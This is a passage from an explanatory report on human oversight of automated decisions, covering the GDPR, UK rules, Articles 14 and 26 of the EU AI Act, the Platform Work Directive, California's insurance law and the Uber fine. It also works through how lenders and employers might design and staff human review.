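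That conclusion seems too strong for many uses. A loan officer can discover that a missed payment belongs to someone else without following every calculation. She can also assess an applicant's income and circumstances independently, then treat the model's score as one piece of evidence. Her position is much weaker if the model gives her only a finished recommendation, and the AP accordingly considers a check on the final output alone less meaningful. However, it accepts that a thorough analysis at that stage can be enough.

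### What an official knew about the system

British public bodies also have a public law duty of inquiry, whether or not a decision is automated. It is known as the Tameside duty, after a 1976 case. The education secretary had ordered Tameside's newly elected council to carry out its predecessor's plan for comprehensive schools, and the House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information he needed to answer it. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats this duty as part of the common law requirement that public bodies act rationally.

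An official advised by an AI system may need information about the system itself. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making* applies the duty to councils whose decisions depend on data they do not fully understand and cannot easily question. A council that cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of important inputs may struggle to defend its decision.

Suppose a council officer uses a score to decide which families get emergency housing first. She reads every file, speaks to the families and sometimes departs from the score. Her involvement looks meaningful, but she has never asked where the scoring model came from, and the supplier developed it using records from a city with a very different population. A family that loses out could argue that she failed to make reasonable inquiries about advice she relied on.

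A data protection claim would focus on her role in the decision, including whether she had suitable training. The Tameside argument concerns what she knew, and what she should have found out, when she made this decision. It could succeed even though a human plainly made the decision, and the family would not have to show that the system used their personal data. If they won, the court could set the decision aside and require the council to make it again.

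The duty is not especially demanding. Courts generally let a public body decide how far to inquire, and they intervene only if no reasonable body could have thought it had enough information. An officer who obtained the supplier's test results and considered whether they applied to her area would probably have met the duty, even if the results later proved wrong. An officer who assumed that the council's procurement team had checked everything would be more open to challenge. The argument does not help the bank's loan applicant, because ordinary lending decisions by private banks are not normally open to judicial review.

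### Are the criteria too vague to design to?

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises comments from businesses and campaigners, who both complained that California's definition was vague but wanted opposite changes. Some argued that what counts as "relevant" information is subjective and that reviewing all of it might be impossible. They proposed changing "relevant" to "necessary", or requiring only that the reviewer be equipped to analyse results when appropriate, not that they examine each one.

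Other commenters feared companies would do the bare minimum. They wanted the rules to require companies to give reviewers enough time and resources, and a thorough description of the system's logic. Some said businesses had already used minimal human involvement to get around New York City's law on automated hiring tools.

This fear is plausible because the definition gives businesses a reason to add a reviewer. Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, advice from an employment law firm, suggests that employers consider changing their processes so that the rules no longer apply, and notes that adequate review may require new procedures and training. Following that advice could lead to much better decisions or to reviewers who do little more than approve the system's output, depending on how the employer reads "adequate".

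The agency rejected both sets of changes. It called its definition "a clear performance-based standard", meaning one that sets the result a business must achieve but not the method. It said reviewers need not examine "all" information, and that the duty to analyse an output already includes spending the necessary time and resources on it. A business that wrongly declares itself outside the rules would be breaking the law.

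The reply is reasonable on method, because a fixed minimum review time would be wrong for most decisions. Nine seconds might be enough to check a date of birth but not to assess a mortgage. The reply is less convincing on the threshold, because a lender that gives its officers six minutes per file cannot tell from the definition whether that is enough and may find out only after an investigation.

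Regulators in Europe have mostly answered such complaints with more guidance. The ICO acknowledges in its draft impact assessment that organisations are unsure how the rules work in practice, and it expects its new guidance to help. It cites a survey of AI adopters in which 84% said they checked automated outputs and 67% reported significant checking. These figures offer limited reassurance because the firms have no common idea of what checking involves. In the Netherlands, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records that respondents asked for clearer definitions and more examples, and wanted to know what legal status the document under consultation would have.

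The strongest evidence that organisations can design to the criteria comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns general aims into features that someone can build or inspect:

- For authority, the job description states that operators may override the system, and the override control is easy to reach.
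- For understanding, users get training on known failures and a plain-language summary of the reasoning in each case.
- For time, each operator has a maximum workload per shift and no other tasks while reviewing.
- For decisions with legal or other serious effects, at least two people review the case independently.

The criteria in this list are specific enough for a bank's software team and managers to use when designing a process. The bank would still have to choose the maximum workload itself, and meeting the criteria would not guarantee compliance, because the EDPS says that the checklist is not a formal test of it.

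The consequences of that uncertainty depend on where the bank operates. In the UK, a bank that doubts whether its officers' involvement is meaningful can usually treat its refusals as ADM and offer applicants the safeguards. In the EU, offering the safeguards is not enough if none of the three exceptions applies, so every refusal could be unlawful if the bank is wrong that six minutes per file is enough for meaningful involvement.

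## Systems that must be built for oversight, and decisions only a person may take

Data protection law often lets an organisation choose whether a person takes part in a decision, but other laws leave it less choice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of certain systems to build them so that people can understand, override and stop them, whether or not a person decides each case. The EU's Platform Work Directive and some American health insurance laws require a few kinds of decision to be taken by a person.

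### Which systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys its credit model from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both.

The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some are part of regulated products covered by Annex I of the Act, such as medical devices. Others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness and managing workers.

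Involving a loan officer in the decision can take a loan refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not change the system's status under the AI Act. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose or area of use. A lender therefore gains little under the AI Act by describing its model as decision support.

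### Five things an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the current text of the oversight duty. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate". This list prescribes few specific features, so the examples here only show how a bank and its supplier might comply.

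Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and to monitor it for anomalies. Suppose the supplier knows its model is unreliable for people who have recently moved to the country, because their credit histories are short. It should tell the bank, and it might provide a weekly chart of refusals for this group. The bank needs someone who reads the chart and knows what a normal week looks like.

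They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system recommends a decision that a person then makes. The supplier could show the model's known error rate beside each score or, as the Dutch regulator suggests, have the officer decide some cases before she sees the score. The bank would have to train her to use these features and give her enough time to do so.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. The supplier might explain the scale of a credit score and show which factors lowered it. The bank has to make sure the officer can understand the explanation and doesn't, for example, mistake a 20% risk of missed payments for a 20% risk of losing the whole loan.

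In any particular situation, overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The supplier needs to provide a control that changes the outcome, including any letter the software has already queued. Only the bank can give overseers the authority to use that control.

The last item is a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. What counts as a safe state is less obvious for a lending model than for a cutting machine. If switching off the model caused every pending application to be refused, the halt would harm the applicants. The supplier could instead design the system to hold applications in a queue, which the bank would need staff to work through.

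None of these items requires a person to read each application. Article 14 requires that a person be able to override a refusal, but not that they decide in each case whether to do so. A bank that qualifies for one of the GDPR's exceptions could therefore send refusals that nobody has read, while its overseers monitor the model as a whole.

### The deployer's staff

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". It may organise its own resources when carrying out the measures the provider has indicated. For instance, the provider might say that an experienced underwriter should check certain scores, but the bank would decide how many underwriters to employ.

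Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and promptly inform the supplier and the authorities. Banks can meet the general monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

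In July 2026 the EU weakened a related duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers no longer have to ensure that their staff have a sufficient level of it; they now only have to take measures to support its development. The change does not lower the standard for overseers, who must still have the necessary competence and training under the current text of Article 26, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

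### Can a provider be responsible for someone's awareness?

The duty on automation bias is the oddest of the five because a supplier can show an inspector an override button, but it cannot ensure that a loan officer at another company stays aware of her own tendency to over-rely on the system.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a journal article on the legal effects of this duty, examines how hard it would be to enforce. It also argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Context matters here because the bank, not the supplier, decides how many files the officer must finish in an hour. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) raises the related problem that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit such requirements.

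A defender of Article 14 can reply that it regulates how the system is designed, not whether the officer actually stays aware. The provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled" to remain aware, and an inspector can check that. One screen might show "REFUSE" in red above a confirmation button, while another shows the applicant's file first and then the score with its error rate. The second gives the officer a much better chance of noticing that she is relying too heavily on the score, and its provider could have complied even if she ignored every prompt.

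This reply deals well with the complaint that providers would be liable for other people's thoughts, but it is less helpful on how much design is enough. A provider might argue that a sentence in the manual about over-reliance enables awareness, and the Act's wording does not clearly rule that out. An officer can also know about automation bias and still miss a mistake. A duty based on how often overseers catch planted errors would be easier to test, and would take account of the bank's workload as well as the provider's screen. The Act currently covers workload only if "necessary support" in Article 26 includes enough time.

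### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A provider could build software that blocks any action until two users have logged in and confirmed the match, but the deployer must supply both people.

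The word "separately" is important. Suppose a stadium uses facial recognition to spot banned spectators, and each of two checkers wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only one in a hundred. If the second checker can see the first's answer, or the same blurred image misleads both, the rate could stay close to one in ten.

The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to arrest or detention. When police use such systems to search recorded footage, Article 26 still bars them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

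### When the duties start

These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply generally from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I. The stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and guidance, and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

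Many older systems will be exempt for longer. The Act will cover a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit of a type and model was lawfully on the market before that date, the provider can keep selling others with the same design. A supplier could therefore launch a credit model in November 2027 and still sell it to new banks in 2029 without meeting Article 14. Lenders often retrain their models on new data, and the regulation's explanation of this grace period does not say whether retraining counts as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

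The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, but the amendment sets no deadline. So far it has published only draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the draft appeared on 19 May, with comments open until 23 June. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and they state that separate guidelines will cover the duties themselves.

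Providers are also waiting for harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, called for more openness in how these bodies develop the standards. Until the standards and guidelines arrive, providers have to judge for themselves what counts as a sufficient defence against automation bias.

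### Account suspensions under the Platform Work Directive

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign their tasks, set their pay and dismiss them. Couriers can lose their income overnight if the app locks them out.

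Article 10(5) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker. The rule covers self-employed people as well as employees. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exception for contract or consent.

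"Restrict" includes any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, such as reduced access to assignments. A platform therefore cannot avoid the rule by leaving a courier's account open while its software stops offering him jobs.

The directive is less clear about what a person must do to "take" a decision, and Article 10(5) contains nothing like the ICO's five criteria for meaningful involvement. Suppose a clerk approves a list of 200 recommended suspensions with one click. The better reading is that the software took those decisions, because the directive distinguishes between decisions that automated systems take and those they only support. But the platform could say that the clerk took all 200.

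Other provisions make this kind of approval harder to defend. The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, and must provide a contact person who can discuss the facts. It must also have enough staff to oversee its systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. The rules protect these staff from dismissal and discipline for doing that work, which addresses the Dutch regulator's concern that reviewers may be afraid to overrule an algorithm.

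Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (2026), and unions warned that some of the late states planned to weaken existing labour laws. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having met it. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) lists with the other three. On deadline day the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

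The delay matters because a directive normally binds private companies only through national law. In most of the EU, a courier whose account is locked by software cannot yet rely on Article 10(5) against the platform, though he still has his rights under the GDPR.

Germany is among the late countries. *Employees without Employers* reports that its upper house, the Bundesrat, was still asking the government for a draft bill this autumn (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026). The Bundesrat suggested requiring food delivery platforms to employ their couriers directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher support a ban on subcontracting. Subcontracting also makes it harder to determine who must decide, because the firm that employs a courier may not be the one whose software locks his account. The directive aims to give people who work through intermediaries the same protection as everyone else, but national laws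 will have to specify which firm is responsible.

### Insurance denials that need a clinician

California's Senate Bill 1120, enacted in 2024, applies a similar rule to health insurance. Insurers can refuse to pay for treatment they consider medically unnecessary, but software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must decide whether the treatment is necessary after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

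The Californian law is more specific than the European directive about who decides and what they must consider. A physician who signed a batch of denials without opening the records would break the Californian law, even though a person had formally made every decision. This specificity makes compliance more expensive, because an insurer has to pay qualified clinicians to read files, while a delivery platform can give the task to any suitably trained manager.

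Both laws focus on decisions that go against the person. The directive lets a platform's software reopen an account without human approval, and California bars software only from denying, delaying or changing care. This directs expensive human review to cases where a mistake would deprive someone of treatment or income. It also gives the organisation a financial reason to approve borderline cases automatically, which helps patients and couriers but may let through some unnecessary treatment or fraud.

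### One suspended courier

Suppose a delivery platform buys software that looks for fraud by its couriers. On a Friday evening, three customers report that one courier never delivered their meals. Location data from his phone put him two streets from each address, and the software recommends suspending him. The table covers the case where the AI Act's duties already apply, the software is high-risk and the country has transposed the directive.

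| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| May the software suspend him by itself? | These articles do not forbid it | No |
| Who has duties? | The software's provider and the platform | The platform |
| What must be in place beforehand? | Ways to interpret, override and stop the system, and trained overseers | People who can take the decision, and enough staff for oversight |
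| What must happen in his case? | The platform must tell him that it uses the system | A person must decide, and the platform must give written reasons |
| How might a wider fault come to light? | Through monitoring while the system is in use | Through an evaluation at least every two years, involving workers' representatives |

Suppose the courier did deliver the meals, but tall buildings in the area distorted his phone's location. A conscientious manager who sees a precise dot on a map, two streets from the customer's door, may well suspend him. The directive gives him a human decision-maker but does not ensure that she has reliable information about what happened. Article 14 could help, because the provider would have to make the system's limits understandable, perhaps by showing a wide circle instead of a dot. But the circle would not help him if the software suspended accounts on Friday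 nights with nobody supervising it. The courier is much safer if both rules apply.

Reserving the decision to a person also makes it slower. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver has assaulted her, software could block the driver's account within seconds. But Article 10(5) makes no exception for emergencies, and even a temporary block is a restriction. The platform must therefore have someone on duty all night or let the driver keep working until morning. A large company can afford a night manager, but a small one may struggle to. The manager's first decision would rest on a single complaint, so the platform should keep that suspension short and have someone with more time and better records decide the next day whether to continue it.

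## Rebuilding a fully automated process

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software suspend drivers from its app. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) ranks the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

### From a fraud flag to a locked account

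Uber's systems monitored drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives two examples of behaviour that the software treated as possible fraud: taking unnecessary detours to inflate the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Drivers flagged for fraud temporarily lost access to their accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a low customer rating could also lead to temporary deactivation, and a persistently low one to permanent deactivation.

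Nobody looked at the case between the flag and the deactivation. CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the AP on the investigation, describes a complete absence of human intervention in its notice *Automated decisions* (2026). The investigation began in France, where 171 drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The AP took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

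The AP found that, between 2018 and 2022, Uber broke the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions and did not tell drivers enough about how it made those decisions. According to the AP, Uber's mistake was to deactivate drivers based on their scores alone. The GDPR does not forbid a company to score its drivers or to deactivate them (PPC Land, 2026).

Uber disputes much of this. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

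The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* predicts that the appeal will test the dispute over permanent deactivations. Uber's position on these is not entirely clear. DutchNews reports that the company says it "no longer" relies on automated systems alone to make them, which suggests that it once did. Even if Uber wins that dispute, it will still have to defend the temporary suspensions. How short they were is relevant to whether they were significant decisions, but a driver who pays weekly rent on his car could reasonably say that losing a Friday and Saturday night was significant enough.

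### Hiring tools that employers called decision support

Uber's old process had no human reviewer, while reviewers at many British employers did little for the candidates who most needed a second look.

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, draws on evidence volunteered by more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO concluded that many of them were probably making solely automated decisions, although most had told it that their tools only supported decisions.

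The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the same report, explains how this happened. A typical tool analyses a candidate's written answers or test results and produces a "fit" score. Employers thought it was enough to require hiring managers to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the lower-scoring ones.

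In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she reads the green files and perhaps some of the amber ones, then glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button. She is still meaningfully involved in the decisions about green candidates.

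Some employers don't use a manager at this stage. The ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns applicants that if they score below a set threshold, they may be rejected before a recruiter can review their application. In a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, 37% said they had automated rejections entirely.

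The ICO's findings cannot show how common any of this is. The employers came forward voluntarily, so they may be more careful than average, and the ICO did not audit them. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, the work examined how employers organised their processes, not outcomes, so it includes no examples of candidates who were harmed. The findings do show that an employer can sincerely believe it has human review when it has none for most of the candidates it rejects.

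The ICO now expects employers either to apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions or to make sure that a person is meaningfully involved in every decision about a candidate.

### Mapping what the process can do to a person

Before choosing, an organisation needs to list every outcome its process can produce, mark the significant ones, and find the last moment at which a person could change each of those. The table shows these steps for an invented ride-hailing company whose software works much as Uber's did.

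| Outcome | Is it significant? | Last moment to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about low ratings | Usually not by itself | Before the warning counts towards a suspension |
| Fewer trip offers | Yes, if the driver's income falls noticeably | Before the software starts diverting trips |
| Withheld payment for one disputed trip | Usually not | Before payday |
| Temporary suspension | Usually yes | Before the account locks |
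| Permanent deactivation | Yes | Before the account closes |

The list should include outcomes that nobody designed as decisions. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes a hiring tool that sends a standard rejection email to everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest for the hiring manager. The email is easy to find on a process map, but the ranking can also lead to rejections, even though no step in the software is called one. If the manager has 100 interviews to offer, for example, nobody opens the file of a candidate ranked 900th, and she hears nothing until the job closes.

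*Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a journal article that reviews European rulings on automated decisions, argues that a series of automated steps, each with a small effect, may fall under Article 22 if their combined effect on someone's livelihood is serious enough. Three automated warnings that lead to an automated suspension are best treated as one process.

Other outcomes may not need a human reviewer. The ICO applies its exception for fixed rules to "kill questions", yes-or-no questions such as whether an applicant has the right to work in the UK. A company can also replace a serious outcome with a milder one. If it suspects a driver of taking a detour, it could withhold the extra fare and leave his account open. That would probably need no reviewer, but it would not be an adequate response if a passenger had reported an assault.

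The last moment when a decision can still be changed is harder to find when the software acts instantly. In Uber's old process, the suspension followed the flag almost immediately, so even a diligent reviewer would have been too late to prevent it. A redesigned process has to leave time for review between the two. The software could queue a recommended suspension and leave the account open until someone has examined it. How long the review can take depends on what could go wrong in the meantime. A day's delay would do little harm if a driver is suspected of taking detours, because the driver might overcharge a few more passengers but the company can refund them.

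A review can help the candidate ranked 900th only if it happens before the manager fills the final interview slot. A review scheduled for the day the job formally closes would be too late.

Once the company has mapped its outcomes, it can choose one of four structures for each. The same process may send warnings automatically but still need a person for every suspension.

### Reviewing every case

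In the most cautious design, a person reviews every proposed outcome before it takes effect. If each review is meaningful, none of the decisions is solely automated, so the special EU and UK rules for solely automated decisions do not apply.

Its weakness is that it gives up much of the saving that led the organisation to automate. The ICO acknowledges that recruitment tools are explicitly designed to reduce human labour. It found the tension between this aim and human involvement most noticeable when employers were rejecting people, which is also when careful review matters most to the candidate.

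If staff review every decision, they also spend a lot of time on people who are getting what they asked for. A loan officer who reads 100 files may spend most of the day confirming approvals that no applicant would have challenged.

### Automating approvals and reviewing refusals

An obvious way to save staff time is to let the software approve cases and have a person examine every case it would refuse. The Platform Work Directive and California's health insurance law both encourage this arrangement. Refusals that a person has properly reviewed fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK replacement.

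The automated approvals are still solely automated decisions because nobody took part in them, so the special rules apply to any that are significant. The ICO treats approval of a benefit as a legal effect, so a British council that automates approvals has to offer the safeguards to successful applicants too. A private lender should probably assume the same, since an approved loan binds the customer to repay it and can do lasting damage if she can't afford to.

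The position in the EU is more open to argument, but a lender there that automates approvals needs one of the three exceptions. An approval that creates a contract has a legal effect, and the GDPR dropped the 1995 directive's allowance for contract decisions that grant the customer's request. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, describes the test as legal effects or a "significant adverse effect", which would exclude purely beneficial decisions that have no legal effect. The word "adverse" does not appear in Article 22 itself. Borrowers rarely complain about approvals, so the risk of enforcement is much lower than for refusals.

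The organisation also has to decide which outcomes count as favourable. If an applicant asks for £10,000 and the software offers £5,000, or offers the full sum at a higher interest rate, the bank may record an approval even though the applicant has been partly refused. It is safer to send a case to a reviewer whenever the software offers less money or worse terms than the person asked for.

This structure works badly when people compete for a fixed number of places. If software automatically fills 80 of 100 jobs, reviewers have only 20 left for everyone else, however strong the remaining applications are. It also saves very little time. The ICO gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 graduate and apprentice roles. At least 9,900 of those will fail at some stage, so reviewing only the failures would spare the company at most 1% of the files.

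### Keeping full automation

A British organisation can usually keep its process fully automated if it adds the required safeguards, including human review for anyone who asks. According to the ICO's *Introduction* to its recruitment findings, an employer that relies on its legitimate interests must meet a three-part test: it has a legitimate purpose, it needs to use the data in this way, and the effect on candidates does not outweigh its interests. If the system uses special category data, the stricter conditions still apply.

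Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new provisions are not retroactive. An employer that automatically rejected a candidate in 2025 has to defend that rejection under the old prohibition.

In the EU, full automation requires one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. A ride-hailing company cannot fully automate suspensions at all once its country has put the Platform Work Directive into law.

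The main weakness is that help comes after the refusal and usually only to people who ask. In an AP survey reported by PPC Land, almost two-fifths of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to intervene. The ICO found that employers who did not think they were using automated decision-making had not set up safeguards for it or told candidates about it.

An employer whose managers only glance at the red files might do best to admit that the red rejections are automated, tell candidates so and direct their challenges to an ordinary procedure for contesting hiring decisions. This would save the managers' time and give rejected candidates a real review. Many of the employers in the ICO's study already had such a procedure, in which a person looks at the decision again, and the ICO called this a good basis to build on.

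### Turning the system into an adviser

A redesign can also limit the software to supplying information, without proposing outcomes, so that nothing happens until a person decides. That person has to reach her own conclusion from the file, whereas someone who reviews every case starts from a proposed outcome, such as "refuse", and looks for a reason to change it.

In the ICO's example of meaningful involvement, a tool ranks candidates by analysing their interview answers. A recruiter then goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, consults other material such as CVs, and decides whether each candidate should progress.

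Most of the employers in the ICO's study thought they already had a process like this. But a tool meant to advise can end up making the decisions without any change to the software, for example when a busy manager sorts candidates by score, works down from the top and stops when she has enough names. The ICO noted in its earlier work on recruitment that many suppliers did not design or market their tools to make decisions, but it now believes employers are using them to do so.

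The legal risk can also move to the supplier, as it did to the credit bureau in the SCHUFA case. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* finds that nominal review does not count as meaningful human involvement if the reviewer has no criteria for interpreting the output or no authority to depart from it. Its cases include the Dutch court rulings on Uber and Ola. An employer that wants the system only to advise should therefore write down what a score of 40 means, what it leaves out and what else the manager must consider before rejecting someone.

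Software design can help a little. The tool could list candidates in random order, or keep the "reject" button inactive until the manager has opened the candidate's answers. But a manager can open the answers without reading them, so the employer also has to give her enough time to read them.

### How many reviewers each structure needs

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a day and its model recommends refusing 30% of them. A careful review takes 12 minutes, and each reviewer can spend six hours a day on files.

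If the bank reviews only the refusals, it has 3,000 cases a day. At 12 minutes each, they take 600 hours, a full day's work for 100 reviewers. At 90 seconds each, they take 75 hours, a full day's work for 12.5 reviewers.

The table extends the sum to all four structures. For full automation, it assumes that 5% of refused applicants ask for a review.

| Structure | Are refusals solely automated? | Are approvals solely automated? | Cases for people each day | Reviewers at 12 minutes | Reviewers at 90 seconds |
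|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case | No, if the review is meaningful | No, if the review is meaningful | 10,000 | 333 | 42 |
| Automate approvals, review refusals | No, if the review is meaningful | Yes | 3,000 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Full automation with safeguards | Yes | Yes | 150 | 5 | 0.6 |
| System as adviser | No, if a person really decides | No, if a person really decides | 10,000 | 333 | 42 |

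These figures cover one day's work. If applications arrive seven days a week and staff work five, the bank needs 140 people to review the refusals at 12 minutes each, plus cover for holidays and sickness.

If each reviewer costs £40,000 a year, using 12.5 reviewers instead of 100 saves the bank £3.5 million a year, which gives it a strong incentive to rush reviews. Applicants bear most of the cost of the mistakes that rushed reviewers miss. The ICO says in its impact assessment that when automated decisions go wrong, the costs often fall on individuals and not on the organisations using the systems.

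A bank can also end up with token review without choosing it. Suppose it starts properly, with 100 reviewers and 12 minutes per refusal. Applications rise by a quarter, which cuts the time to 9.6 minutes. Ten reviewers leave and the bank doesn't replace them, which cuts it to 8.6 minutes. Then a software update raises the refusal rate from 30% to 40%, leaving about six and a half minutes per file. Nobody decided to cut review time almost in half, and the procedure manual still describes the original process. The bank would notice the change only if it tracked minutes per case.

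A short review can still be meaningful. Ninety seconds may be enough to spot that an applicant entered her salary as £300 instead of £30,000, but it is too short to find out whether a missed payment belongs to someone else. If 2,400 of the 3,000 refusals needed two minutes each and the other 600 needed 20, the bank could handle them all with 47 reviewers. It would need a sound rule for telling the two groups apart, because a hard case classed as easy would get only a two-minute review.

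The bank can also reduce the number of refusals that need review. If a third of them result from missing documents, it could ask for the documents before the model makes a recommendation. If all those applicants then qualified, the daily total would fall to 2,000 cases, and the bank would need 67 reviewers to spend the full 12 minutes on each.

### What organisations have disclosed about redesigns

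There is little public evidence on what such changes cost. The ICO estimates in its impact assessment that reading its new guidance will cost each organisation £111. It also expects costs for changing systems, contracts and procedures, but does not quantify them and attributes most of them to the legislation. The government expects the Act to save businesses about £4.7 million a year in legal advice on using AI. Neither figure includes the wages of human reviewers.

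Some employers that the ICO initially contacted had stopped using automated recruitment, saying they no longer had a business need for it. Their experience is therefore little evidence of how much money or effort it takes to add people to a process that an organisation wants to keep.

Uber is the best-known example of a company that has changed a fully automated process. According to the Dutch data protection authority (AP), Uber's software used to deactivate drivers without anyone looking at the case. Uber says that people now review cases and that drivers can appeal, and the AP accepts that the violations have stopped. But in its statement to the Associated Press, Uber did not say how many reviewers it employs, how long they spend on a case or how often they overrule the software. Without those figures, an outsider cannot tell whether the new reviews are closer to the 12-minute version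 or the 90-second one.

If 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, as Uber said in its defence, one reviewer could have spent an hour on each case and finished in about 21 six-hour days. The cost of review can hardly have been an obstacle for these cases. It may have been one for the fraud suspensions, but according to The Next Web, the AP has not published how many drivers the automated suspensions affected.

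## Escalation rules that send some cases to a person

Escalation means passing a case from the automated path to a person under a stated rule. A bank that cannot give every application 12 minutes of a loan officer's time needs such a rule to choose which ones get it. Some rules use only fixed facts about the case. Others use an estimate of how likely the software is to be wrong, and the most elaborate also use an estimate of how likely the reviewer is to be wrong.

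### Fixed triggers

A fixed trigger sends every case that meets a stated condition to a person, whatever the model's score. The bank might escalate every application for more than £25,000, every applicant it knows to be vulnerable, every file without proof of income, and everyone who asks for a person. Staff can easily understand such rules, and an auditor can check from the logs whether the software followed them.

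The amount of a loan is a poor measure of what is at stake for the applicant. A £600 loan to repair the car someone drives to work may matter more to them than a £30,000 loan for a new kitchen matters to another applicant. Vulnerability is a better measure, but the software can only act on recorded information, which may include health data, and the law restricts the use of health data in automated decisions. The bank could instead let any applicant ask for help from a person without giving a reason.

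An escalation rule for missing data has to run before the software fills in the missing values. If the system has already replaced an unknown income with an average one, the score may look as reliable as any other. A request that a person make the decision can trigger escalation only if it comes before the automated decision. A later request leads to human intervention instead.

### Deriving an uncertainty threshold

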